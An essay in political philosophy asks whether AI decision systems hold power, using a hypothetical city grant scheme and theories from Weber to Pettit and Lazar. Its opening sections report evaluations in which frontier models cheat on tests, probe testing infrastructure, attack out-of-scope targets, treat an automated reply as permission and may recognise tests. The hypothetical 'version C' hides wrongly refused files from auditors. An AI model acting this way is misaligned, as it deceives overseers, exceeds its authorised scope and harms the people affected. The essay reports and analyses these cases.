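The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate for Sol at 12.6% of tests. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating, and regards its results as lower bounds because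 that model may miss cases.

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that the details of training substantially influence cheating. This is consistent with a learned proxy, but also with an emergent goal, because training produces both.

Asking the models did not settle much, since they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning while working often did not mention the cheating, though sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI says that its use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. A clerk who openly wondered whether an action was against the rules and then took it would get less benefit of the doubt, but a model's written reasoning is a less certain guide to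 what produced its action.

### When the usual route is closed

AISI once accidentally blocked the usual route by setting up a cybersecurity task so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept looking for a way and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In grant terms, this resembles version C looking for a new place to put its contested files. It was a single case, though, and AISI called it a stand-out one.

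After declaring a security incident, AISI reviewed a larger set of 122 runs and found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which a model had acted outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 cases in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol accounted for the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The other 44 runs had no cases. Evenly scattered errors would not cluster like this, so something about the model seems to matter. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the models how they could and could not use the open internet, which AISI named as a potential contributing cause.

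AISI later ran simulations, with no access to live systems, to measure how often OpenAI's models completed attacks on software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. It also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside them, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour.

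Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra may have been pursuing an aim and taking whatever permission it could get, or it may have learned in training to ask first but not to wait for a real answer.

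OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI designed one of these tests after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. In that test, which used difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Its results for the older pair agree with AISI's, with GPT-5.6 going beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates were low.

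Both sets of results could be correct. A habit of staying within bounds may hold in tasks that resemble a known incident and fail in others. An aim that persisted across settings should have appeared in both, unless Astra recognised one of them as a test. AISI considers such recognition the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its own. For someone deciding whether to delegate work to Astra, a rate from either test is weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks unlike those tested.

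### Preferences that nobody specified

The strongest claims about emergent goals come from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers ask models what they would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, to average out any preference for the option that came first. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average value and a spread around it. Let $d$ be the amount by which the average value of $x$ exceeds that of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their two variances. The model then puts the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ at

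$$\Phi(d/s),$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ and $s$ are both 1, the system chooses $x$ about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a set of values fitted to a model's choices predicted them better as models grew larger. Haphazard choices would not be predictable in this way. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% in the largest models. By their calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which they called selfish. If they are right, even ordinary chatbots cannot safely be described as "without self-interest", and LaCroix's view that an AI system has no values except those programmed into it needs revising.

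Later work weakens this reading. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a real preference should carry over to a stronger version of the same thing. If a model would rather restore a damaged forest than open a museum, it should not switch to the museum when the restoration becomes more thorough. They built 100 ladders of seven statements each, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every statement with 30 others. On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves rose or stayed level at every step. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning on, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.3%.

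This measure is strict, because one small dip fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps independently had a 0.917 probability of going the right way, about 59.5% of curves would pass, so the average is consistent with roughly one wrong step in twelve. The models clearly had tendencies, since a statement's place on its ladder helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models usually gave nearly the same answer when asked the same question 20 times, so chance does not explain the dips, and the inconsistency appears when the question changes slightly. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that the models are sensitive to framing and to surface features of the prompt, but they varied how strong each statement was and did not test wording by itself.

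Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, which predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the texts.

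Texts written for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so they did no better than chance. The models could have written better, because texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. When success would fund something plainly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no cause attached, perhaps because developers had trained the models to avoid harm. The models' own rankings, however, made no detectable difference. The incentive models of agency theory would predict the same for a delegate that states clear preferences but has no desire to satisfy them.

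These results count against treating a ranking as a goal, at least for writing tasks. They do not rule out that larger models, or models that work for days on a single task, pursue some of what they rank highly. When Mazeika and colleagues asked their own open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time, but this only shows how the models answer questions.

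### An aim or something that looks like one

As Ajayi and colleagues note, philosophers have long objected that one can represent almost any fixed set of choices as the pursuit of some value. Being able to fit an aim to past behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system has one. The evidence is stronger if the system finds new ways to reach the same result when the old ones are blocked, but how much stronger depends on how far its habits could produce that behaviour without an aim.

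Suppose an observer thinks version C is ten times as likely to have a collection of habits as to have an aim. The staff close three routes, one after another, and each time the system finds a new one. If a system with an aim would find a new route 80% of the time and one with only habits 20% of the time, each success multiplies the odds of an aim by four. Three successes therefore raise the probability of an aim from about 9% to about 86%. But developers now train systems on a vast range of tasks with obstacles, and such a system may have learned habits for getting round most obstacles. If habits would succeed 70% of the time, three successes raise the probability only to about 13%.

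One could reasonably say that a system with habits this flexible has an aim, whatever goes on inside it, but using that word would not help the city predict what the system will do next. A system with an aim should keep adjusting when it meets an obstacle unlike any in its training, whereas a collection of habits will at some point stop working. The tests also do not show exactly what the aim is. Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is compatible with aiming at a high score, at whatever the scoring program accepts, or at finishing the task by any means available. These aims would lead to different behaviour only in situations that METR did not set up.

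A system that can tell a test from real use could also pass all three tests and behave differently afterwards. The city can make its tests harder to detect than AISI's, because it can send its invented applications in with the ordinary post. AISI had to build a simulation, which Astra may have detected.

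## The case that power needs someone who wants the outcome

Whether version C has an aim matters for more than the city's predictions. On one long-standing view, power is the ability to get what one wants, so a system that wants nothing holds no power, however much harm its decisions do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Power is the capacity to get what one wants.
2. A system without aims wants nothing.
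3. So when such a system acts in ways its principal does not want, it is not exercising power.

People disagree about whether power requires wanting an outcome, and about whether the AI systems that now act for others lack aims.

### Power as getting one's way

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known definition of power, the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The German original, which Gabriel reproduces in *Macht* (2018), is closer to "even against resistance", so power doesn't require anyone to resist. A city that could refuse a grant over an applicant's objections has power over her even if she never objects.

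Weber also remarked that rulers often appear formally as the servants or agents of the people they rule, and that this does not disprove their authority. So a delegate, such as the clerk, can be more than an instrument. By Weber's definition, version A lacks power because it has no will to carry out, so it would lack power even if it worked for nobody.

Russell (1938), in *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects" and treated it as a quantity. One person has more power than another if he achieves many intended effects and the other achieves only a few. This comparison fails when people achieve different things. If two artists both want to paint well and to be rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, nobody can tell which has more power. Version A's power is easier to measure. It decides 10,000 applications a year but intends nothing, so by Russell's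 definition it has no power.

Other philosophers have looked at what a person could achieve rather than what she does achieve. Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, made power depend on what would happen if a person wanted one outcome or its opposite. Similarly, on one common analysis of ability, a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves "ability" for agents, so a glass has a disposition to break when struck but no abilities. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people misapply active verbs when they say that the wind blows, and he might have thought the same of "the system refused her application".

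The entry also separates two senses of being able to do something, only one of which involves control. A player who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, but didn't control the result. Version A is able to refuse a particular household only in the sense that the player was able to roll a six.

These are decisions about how to use words, and the encyclopedia describes the boundaries of agency and action as contentious and probably vague. Any good reason to require wanting the outcome has to come from cases where wanting it seems to make the difference.

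### Abizadeh's tests

Abizadeh offers the most careful set of such cases. He allows for power without intentional actions, but holds that whoever has power must be able to favour an outcome. He sets aside the "causal powers" that metaphysicians attribute to any object.

A man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief who sees it robs him. The man helped cause the robbery, since it would not have happened if he had kept the wallet in his pocket, but he did not exercise power over the thief. Similarly, a would-be leader who orders people to march and is loudly refused has caused the refusal without exercising power.

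Abizadeh explains both cases by what he calls the welcome test. An agent passes it after the fact if he favoured the outcome that occurred, and before the fact if the outcome would come about were he to favour it. The almsgiver fails the after-the-fact version, but if he were an undercover police officer displaying his wallet to make a known mugger strike, the same gesture would be an exercise of power.

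The before-the-fact version also covers people who dislike the power they have. John Stuart Mill deplored the authority that Victorian law gave him over his wife. He still had it, because he would have got his way over her if he had wanted to.

Abizadeh adds two requirements for cases where someone exercises power by acting. Under the intentional action test, the outcome must come about through the agent's intentional actions. Under the linkage test, the fact that she favours the outcome must help explain the intention on which she acts. She need not intend the outcome itself, and he gives two odd cases to show why.

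In one, a household god has arranged things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly he ends up treating her well, and the reverse. As long as he doesn't know this, the Bumbling Master never gets what he wants and never exercises power. Once he notices, he can treat her badly by setting out to treat her well. His preference now explains his intention, so he passes, although Russell's definition would exclude him because the effect is not the intended one. (One may doubt whether anybody can sincerely intend what he knows will not happen.)

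The other case is a prime minister who cannot predict the results of any of her options and is indifferent between the possible results. Her choice will change many lives, so it would be absurd to deny that her office gives her power over what follows. Abizadeh's solution is that she still favours having whatever happens result from her own decision. She thus favours a package made up of her action, its results and her part in bringing them about. He applies the same reasoning to a senior civil servant who cares only about following correct procedure.

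This solution seems strained. A civil servant might follow procedure, not care about the results, and be just as content if somebody else had produced them. She would have power before the fact, since she would get her way if she came to favour an outcome. But she would fail the linkage test when she refused an application, while a colleague who likes being the one who decides would pass it. If she exercises power too, then favouring an outcome matters less than Abizadeh thinks.

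The almsgiver example is also weaker support than it first appears. The almsgiver and the police officer make the same gesture and meet the same thief, but they differ in knowledge as well as desire, because the officer knows what is about to happen. Knowledge may explain part of the difference that Abizadeh attributes to desire. An almsgiver who expected to lose his wallet and took it out anyway would be a harder case.

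### The grant scheme under the tests

The table applies the tests to the three versions of the grant system, the clerk, and the selfless charity accountant.

| Delegate | Outcome | Does it favour the outcome? | Does that explain an intentional act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 300 scattered refusals | No | No |
| Version B | Refusals of badly written applications | No | No |
| Version C | Files kept out of the staff's sample | Yes, if an aim is enough | Yes, if an aim is enough |
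| Clerk | Thick files rejected unread | Yes, for the free afternoon | Yes |
| Accountant | Money moved to flood relief | Yes | Yes |

The clerk has nothing against the applicants, but he favours the refusals because they free his afternoon, which is why he signs them. The accountant passes the tests just as clearly and gains nothing, so the tests require a favoured outcome but not self-interest. Even if Diella's disclaimer of personal ambition is true, it would not show that a system like Diella holds no power.

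Unless a habit counts as a preference, Version B favours no outcome, so it doesn't pass the before-the-fact test just because its refusals vary with its habit. If training had taught it to mark down long applications, long ones would have failed. But refusals based on a printed table of points also vary with the numbers in the table, and the table has no preferences.

If version C's aim counts as favouring, it exercises power over the 200 wrongly refused households whose files it marked "awaiting documents", because it hides those files to achieve its aim. The other 100 wrong refusals don't serve its aim, so it exercises no more power over those households than version A does, even though both groups have the same leaking roofs and received the same letter from the city.

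None of this shows that the power belongs to the city. The city did not want the wrong refusals either, so by the simplest reading of the welcome test, nobody exercised power over the 300 households. But Abizadeh holds that people also exercise power in producing results they regret, provided they prefer on balance to go on acting as they do. His example is members of the upper classes whose actions foreseeably help perpetuate poverty. If the city knows that its system makes mistakes and keeps it because reading every file would cost too much, it exercises power over the people the system wrongly refuses.

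By this reasoning, the city would also exercise power when the clerk refuses people, provided it knows that some clerks cut corners. That need not be a problem, because the city and its clerk could both exercise power over the same applicant. In another of Abizadeh's cases, three assassins push a car with a victim in the boot over a cliff. Any two could have done it, so no single push was decisive, but each assassin exercised some power over the outcome.

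### Power and luck

People can also get what they want without any power, and the political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding based their accounts of power on this. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out Barry's terms. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. You have more power the wider the range of opposition against which you would be decisive.

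Suppose a committee of three is voting on whether to repair roofs before wiring. The motion needs two votes, and one councillor favours it. If each of her colleagues is equally likely to vote either way, the motion passes 25% of the time when she stays at home and 75% of the time when she votes for it. Her luck is 25% and her decisiveness is 50 percentage points. If her colleagues then come to agree with her, so that each votes for the motion 90% of the time, it passes 81% of the time without her and 99% with her. She gets her way more often, but her decisiveness has fallen to 18 points. Her power hasn't changed, because she still has one vote to use against any opposition.

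Dowding argued that some groups are "systematically lucky": the way society is organised gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists benefit, for example, when politicians with short time horizons avoid policies that would hurt business. Dowding thought that a challenge to such a group's interests would show whether it had power or was merely lucky, since a merely lucky group would be unable to respond.

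Barry did not accept this use of his distinction. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), he argued that the reasons for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would apply equally to voters. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on their normal business. They also think calling the result luck hides the political choices behind it. Luck does not explain why countries with social democratic histories, such as those of Scandinavia, have given capitalists a different amount of power.

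Abizadeh replies to Barry and Dowding by describing what he calls elicitory power, which needs no intentional action. For example, a mafia godfather's henchmen know his objectives so well that they kill a troublesome police officer without a word from him. The godfather did nothing, but his henchmen would try to bring about whatever he wanted. For elicitory power, only the welcome test matters, though the outcome has to pass both forms of it.

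The before-the-fact version separates power from luck. Someone who lives beside a water system that will run without maintenance for his whole life reliably benefits from it, but he has no power over what it supplies, because it would still supply water if he came to prefer kombucha. By contrast, a small business owner whose family ties keep him from moving has low taxes because hundreds of other small owners would leave if the government raised them. If all these owners came to need educated workers, and so wanted higher taxes to pay for schools, the government would raise taxes. According to Abizadeh, the immobile owner has power because the policy follows what he wants, even though his own wishes don't cause it.

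A follower of Barry can object that the policy depends on what the *other* owners want. If the immobile owner alone came to favour higher taxes, nothing would change. Abizadeh reaches his result by varying the preferences of the whole class together, arguing that the owners' shared position in the economy explains why they agree. He acknowledges that this may be the most controversial type of power he defends. One can accept that the godfather has power and still say that the immobile owner is lucky.

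On either account, the people who write well under version B are lucky but not powerful. They get grants more easily than their neighbours, but if they wanted new furniture instead of sound roofs, B would still reward their prose and the city would still pay for roofs. Version B itself is not even lucky, because luck in Barry's sense also requires wanting something.

Yet B can resemble the godfather. Suppose another charity learns what the system rewards and starts rewriting its clients' applications in clear prose. Its volunteers adapt to B's habit much as the henchmen adapt to their boss's wishes, and they would adapt again if the habit changed. Abizadeh would have to say that the godfather has power over his henchmen but B has none over the volunteers, because B has a habit rather than a preference.

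In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund also object to defining power as intentional and as furthering the wants of the powerful, because such definitions exclude the less direct ways power operates. Anyone who agrees with them will reject the argument's first premise.

### Whether a machine can favour an outcome

Those who accept that power requires wanting must decide what can want something. They cannot limit wanting to beings with minds, because their argument is meant to leave power with the city, and a city has no mind either.

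The philosopher Christian List has an answer for the city. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that some organised groups are agents that can bear responsibility for their actions over and above their individual members. Cases like this one help explain why a group's attitudes need not match those of most of its members. A panel of three gives a grant only if a house is in bad repair and the household is poor. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks the house is in bad repair but the household isn't poor, and Carla thinks the household is poor but the house isn't in bad repair. If the panel votes on each condition and then applies its rule, each condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel's decision is to approve the grant, although two of its three members would refuse it.

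In a 2021 article, List extended the comparison to AI. He defines an intentional agent as anything that has states representing its surroundings, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. This definition does not require consciousness, and version C arguably meets it. List did not conclude that such systems should be blamed for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on the article, explains that he was worried about "responsibility gaps", harms for which no person is fully responsible. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers had designed it to be moral or somebody had agreed to take on the liability. The comment objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

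A related view, which Daniel Dennett made famous in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is that a system has an aim if attributing the aim to it reliably predicts its behaviour, and no further fact about its internal workings is needed. Version C then favours a low count of reversed decisions if assuming that it does predicts where it will hide the next file. A thermostat is an obvious difficulty for this view. It "favours" 20 degrees and usually gets it, and it would get 22 if it "favoured" 22, so it seems to have power over everyone in the building who feels too warm.

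Defenders of this view can reply that attributing an aim should predict something a simpler description misses. A description of the thermostat's switch already predicts everything the thermostat does. But a list of version C's habits stops predicting well when the staff close one route and C finds another, so attributing an aim to C helps predict its behavior.

On the opposing view, which Abizadeh's own theory shares, favouring requires mental states. He holds that intentional states are subjective and that preferences respond to judgement. Someone who prefers vanilla sorbet to chocolate merely for its taste may come to prefer chocolate, all things considered, if she learns of a good reason not to have the vanilla. Nothing in the description of version C suggests that it could change in this way. If the staff explained that its hidden files left families under leaking roofs, it might hide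 the files elsewhere, but it would not evaluate whether its target, a low count of reversals, was worth having.

Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests, in which models wrote no better for the outcomes they ranked highly, give this view some support. The result doesn't count against the predictive view, though, because on that view too, a ranking that fails to predict effort is not an aim.

The predictive view has a strong reply about human beings. Nobody can directly observe the clerk's wish for a free afternoon, so the city has to infer it from what he does. People also readily say that a fanatic has power, even though no argument would change his mind. Those who require mental states can answer that the fanatic still understands what he wants, and that the city's aims come from people who want houses repaired. But nobody wants the low count that version C pursues, unless C does.

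Both positions assume a line that a system either crosses or does not. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) recommend dropping this assumption and studying agency in several dimensions and degrees. They write that many philosophers regard treating artefacts as agents as a category mistake, while technologists tend to deny that there is any real difference. As an example of the technologists' view, they quote a tweet by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". If Symons and Abumusab are right, we cannot use the argument from wanting to give a simple yes or no for systems like version C. We can conclude only that the less a system favours anything, the less power its slack involves.

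It may also matter why somebody is asking. Following the philosopher Peter Morriss, Abizadeh lists three uses for the concept of power: working out how to get things done, assigning responsibility, and judging social arrangements. The staff have a practical reason to treat version C as holding power over the files it hides, because changing its aim would change what happens to those files. They have little reason to blame it, since on Abizadeh's account blame requires the capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. Whether the system wants anything seems least important for judging the arrangement as a whole, because a household that B refuses every year would be no better off if B wanted something.

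## The case that uncontrolled discretion is enough for power

On the rival view, a party has power over you if it can seriously affect your life and nobody keeps it in check, whatever its aims. The case for this view starts with a household that version B refuses every year. The household's roof leaks, it cannot argue with the system, and almost certainly nobody at the city will reread its file.

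John Dewey came close to this view in 1926, when he wrote that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) uses Dewey's remark as its epigraph and gives rough conditions for when an automated system itself holds power. The system must be able to substantially affect someone and able to do otherwise, and no other agent may have effective control over it. Lazar writes that a system that meets these conditions "very likely" has power over that person.

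Lazar thinks a system that applies pre-programmed rules may be only a tool, in which case the power belongs to the people who deployed it. But if the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale those people cannot control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. He thinks this requires much less than consciousness or moral responsibility, and he regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases".

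### How much a system can affect people

Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people are subject to it. All three versions of the grant system decide one narrow matter for 10,000 households, but they differ in how strongly they affect a person. Version A wrongly refuses 5% of the households that deserve a grant. If 600 of the 1,000 badly written applications deserve a grant, version B wrongly refuses half of those 600.

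A tiny effect on each person can also amount to a great deal of power over a group. Suppose that a million people are about to vote, that each is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, and that a chatbot they all use raises the first candidate's chance with each voter from 50% to 50.25%. That candidate's expected lead is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.5025 - 0.4975) = 5{,}000$$

votes. Chance typically shifts the lead by only about 1,000, so the first candidate almost always wins, although no voter would notice the influence. The chatbot needs no political aim to do this, since a learned habit of describing one candidate a little more warmly would be enough. If it favoured one candidate in some conversations and the other in the rest, at random, the effects would cancel out.

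### Whether a program could do otherwise

When we say that the clerk could have read the thick files, we usually mean that he would have read them if he had chosen to. If Lazar's condition means the same for machines, a system that chooses nothing cannot meet it, and power requires wanting after all. Lazar does not explain how "could have" applies to a program, so we can try some readings that leave choice out.

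| | Might the same file have got a different answer? | Would a different file have got a different answer? | Had nobody else settled the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among applicants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Printed table of points | No | Yes | No |
| Version A | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Version A with chance removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version B | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

If the test for power is whether the same file might have got a different answer, version A passes only because its developers let it pick some answers partly by chance. If they made it always give its most likely answer, it would lose its power on this reading, though it would still refuse families whose roofs leak. If the test is whether a different file would have got a different answer, the printed table passes too.

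The question of whether someone else had already settled the answer fits Lazar's contrast between pre-programmed rules and learning much better. Somebody wrote the numbers in the printed table, but nobody at the city decided how a leaking roof compares with dangerous wiring, so the system's ranking determines that each time it compares the two.

Version A also passes this test, but not by accident, because it weighs the damage in most files correctly and its position lets it refuse any of the 10,000 applicants, whether it reads their files well or badly. Similarly, a judge who mishears a witness already had power over the defendant before her mistake. Abizadeh's tests for exercising power concern the 300 wrong refusals, whereas Lazar's conditions concern A's relation to every applicant.

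But this reading makes the ability to do otherwise nearly the same as the absence of control, so whether the system has power depends mostly on the control condition. People can also control one aspect of a system's decisions and not another. If the staff find six wrong refusals in their sample of 200, they can estimate the rate for all 10,000 files at between about 1% and 6%, and they can replace the system if they dislike that. They have fair control over how often version A goes wrong but hardly any over which families it fails. One could therefore say that the city has power over the scheme while the system has power over the individual file.

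### Discretion and dependence

The sociologist Barry Barnes put discretion at the centre of power long before this debate. In *The Nature of Power* (1988), he treated power as a capacity for action that a society has because its members know what to expect of one another. On his account, the people who have power are those with discretion over the use of that capacity, and authority is power minus discretion.

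In the grant scheme, the capacity consists of builders who trust the city's promise to pay, a bank that honours it and applicants who accept the letter as final. A clerk who must approve every application scoring above 60 has authority, because the bank acts on his signature, but he has no power in Barnes's sense. If nobody checks the scores and he starts adjusting them, he gains some power.

Barnes's discretion is therefore wider than the leeway a principal grants on purpose. It would cover version C's use of the "awaiting documents" pile even if the city had strictly limited that pile to incomplete files. C's power comes from the gap in the city's control, while its aim explains only why it used that gap.

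It is less clear whether Version B has discretion. It may have discretion because the city left the weighing to it, or it may have none because its habit determines the result each time. Barnes was writing about people, who can notice that they have leeway and decide what to do with it. B probably can't do either.

A definition by the sociologist Richard Emerson avoids the problem by looking at the other party. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he equated the power of one actor, $a$, over another, $b$, with the dependence of $b$ on $a$:

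$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}.$$

$b$ depends more on $a$ the more $b$ values what it can get through $a$, and less the more easily $b$ can get it elsewhere. Suppose a new roof is worth $6,000 to a household and a charity would pay for half of the roofs the city refuses. A refusal then costs the household $3,000 on average. If the charity closes, a refusal costs the full $6,000. By this rough measure, the system's power over the household has doubled, though the system itself has not changed.

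Emerson's equation also works in the other direction. The clerk depends on applicants a little, because he would rather not receive angry letters or have them complain to his manager, so they have a little power over him. Version A values nothing that an applicant could give or withhold, so the applicant has no power over it. Its lack of self-interest makes the relationship more one-sided. (It also leaves a dishonest builder with nothing to offer as a bribe, which was the attraction of Diella.)

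Emerson had people and groups in mind, and the household also depends on the city, since the money is the city's. If the city let any refused applicant have a caseworker make a new decision, the household would depend much less on the system but just as much on the city.

### The master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the best-known argument that unused power matters. He defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. A kindly master may never interfere with the person he enslaves, but that person still needs the master's permission to live as they do, because the master could change his mind.

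On this view, the master's good character makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, for Pettit, domination persists unless the master is stopped by something outside him or by a disabling inner restraint, such as a deep-seated neurosis.

By analogy, a year without a wrong refusal would not free applicants from the grant system's power if 9,800 files still went unchecked. But the analogy is limited because the master has a will, which he could use differently tomorrow. His case shows that power doesn't require a wish to interfere, but not that it can exist where nothing could form such a wish. Abizadeh could accept everything in his case, since the master, like John Stuart Mill in his marriage, would get his way if he wanted to.

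In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) use Pettit's theory to argue for automating government. On Pettit's account, only an agent who can interfere intentionally can dominate, and they hold that automated systems have neither wills nor intentions. People whom a police officer may search on "reasonable suspicion" are at the mercy of his judgement, whereas nobody's fate depends on a machine's mood or on showing it enough deference.

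They anticipate the reply that such systems merely pass on the will of the officials who install them. They concede this for a bank's loan algorithm if customers have no say in who runs the bank, cannot contest its decisions and would not accept its reasons. They think the reply fails for a public system if the people's representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

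Version B would fail these conditions because nobody would accept clumsy sentences as a reason to refuse a new roof. But it is also an awkward case for the argument behind them. Sparks and Jayaram expect an automated system to follow rules laid down in advance, and B consistently follows a rule that nobody laid down. Its decisions express neither the council's will nor its own. Pettit calls an unwelcome decision "tough luck" if officials reached it under fair and contestable conditions. That phrase hardly suits a household refused every year under the same unadopted rule.

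Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, also follows Pettit but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Maas argues that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective. On this view, AI systems dominate the people subject to them, who include every citizen of a modern digital society. Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach that socio-economic structures make possible.

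Sparks and Jayaram disagree with Maas because they treat different parts of Pettit's theory as essential. Sparks and Jayaram ask whose will a person is subject to, while Maas asks whether anybody can call the power to account. Pettit says a dominator must be an agent, so Maas has to show either that these systems are agents or that Pettit was wrong to require one.

### Domination without a dominator

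Several philosophers think he was wrong. Their leading example is the worker who owns no land or tools and must find an employer to live. Before she takes a job, no particular employer has power over her, but she is already unfree because she cannot reasonably refuse to put herself under some employer's power. Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination, meaning domination that comes from how society distributes property.

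Frank Lovett, who sides with Pettit, insists that anyone who is dominated has a master. The usual reply to examples like the worker's is that laws and customs make domination possible, but the people who use them do the dominating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms in some factories now set workloads, cut paid hours and dismiss people, and workers typically have no way to contest this. Pettit's side would say that the company dominates its workers through software. Their critics could say that the whole arrangement dominates them. Neither side would need to call the software a master.

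Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger helps more with the grant system. A mugger in a park could overpower a man or a woman, but in a sexist society he can expect punishment only if he attacks the man. Gädeke holds that only the woman is dominated, because the society denies her equal standing.

Version A makes errors across all kinds of households, many of which could write the city a persuasive complaint. Version B refuses the households that write badly. If a complaint has to be in writing, the people B harms are the least able to object. On Gädeke's approach, this is a strong reason to see domination under B and not under A, whether or not B is an agent.

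Lazar, by contrast, holds that agents ultimately exercise power, though he accepts that structures shape who has power over whom. He thinks other concepts can describe how structures distribute good and bad prospects. His conditions also concern control by some *other* agent, which implies that the system is already an agent of some kind. They therefore work best for identifying which agents hold power.

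### Actors that need no intentions

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues avoid the question of agency by comparing AI systems with institutions. They argue that we treat states and companies as actors because of their position in society, although neither has human qualities, and that some AI systems now occupy a similar position. The printing press amplified speech for people who already had something to print, but today's AI systems, in their view, wield power in their own right. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues divide that power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds.

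The comparison leaves out much of what makes a company an actor. A company has people authorised to speak for it and procedures for reaching decisions, like the one by which List's three-member panel approves a grant that most of its members would refuse. An electricity grid is also central to society, but it is not an actor. Proponents of the comparison do say that AI systems increasingly possess "decision-making power over consequential outcomes", which a grid lacks, but whether AI systems have such power is the point in dispute.

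Actor-network theory, an approach to social research that Bruno Latour helped to found, defines an actor much more broadly, as anything that makes a difference. Latour's examples include a hammer, a basket and a cat. In the grant scheme, the AI system is an actor, but so are the application form, the blurred photographs and the rule about sampling 200 files. This definition is useful for investigating how a household lost its grant, since the form may matter as much as the system. But it doesn't identify who holds power, because everything that contributed to the refusal is an actor in the same sense.

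Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object that actor-network theory neglects power and accountability. They also reject the common assumption that agency is a property AI systems have in some amount. They prefer to study how people come to treat something as an agent that can answer for what it does, a process that the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues call social licensing. Diella's title, avatar and address to parliament look like attempts to obtain such a licence.

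### Rivers, lotteries and markets

If power requires no desire, unexpected things may have it. A village depends on its river for water and can lose everything in a flood, so by Emerson's equation the river has power over the village, if we drop his restriction to people and groups.

Theorists of domination have met a similar problem among human beings, which they call "cheap domination". Keith Dowding pointed out that some group of people could always act together to stop any given person from doing what she wants. If that possibility amounts to domination, everyone is dominated all the time and nobody can reasonably complain of it.

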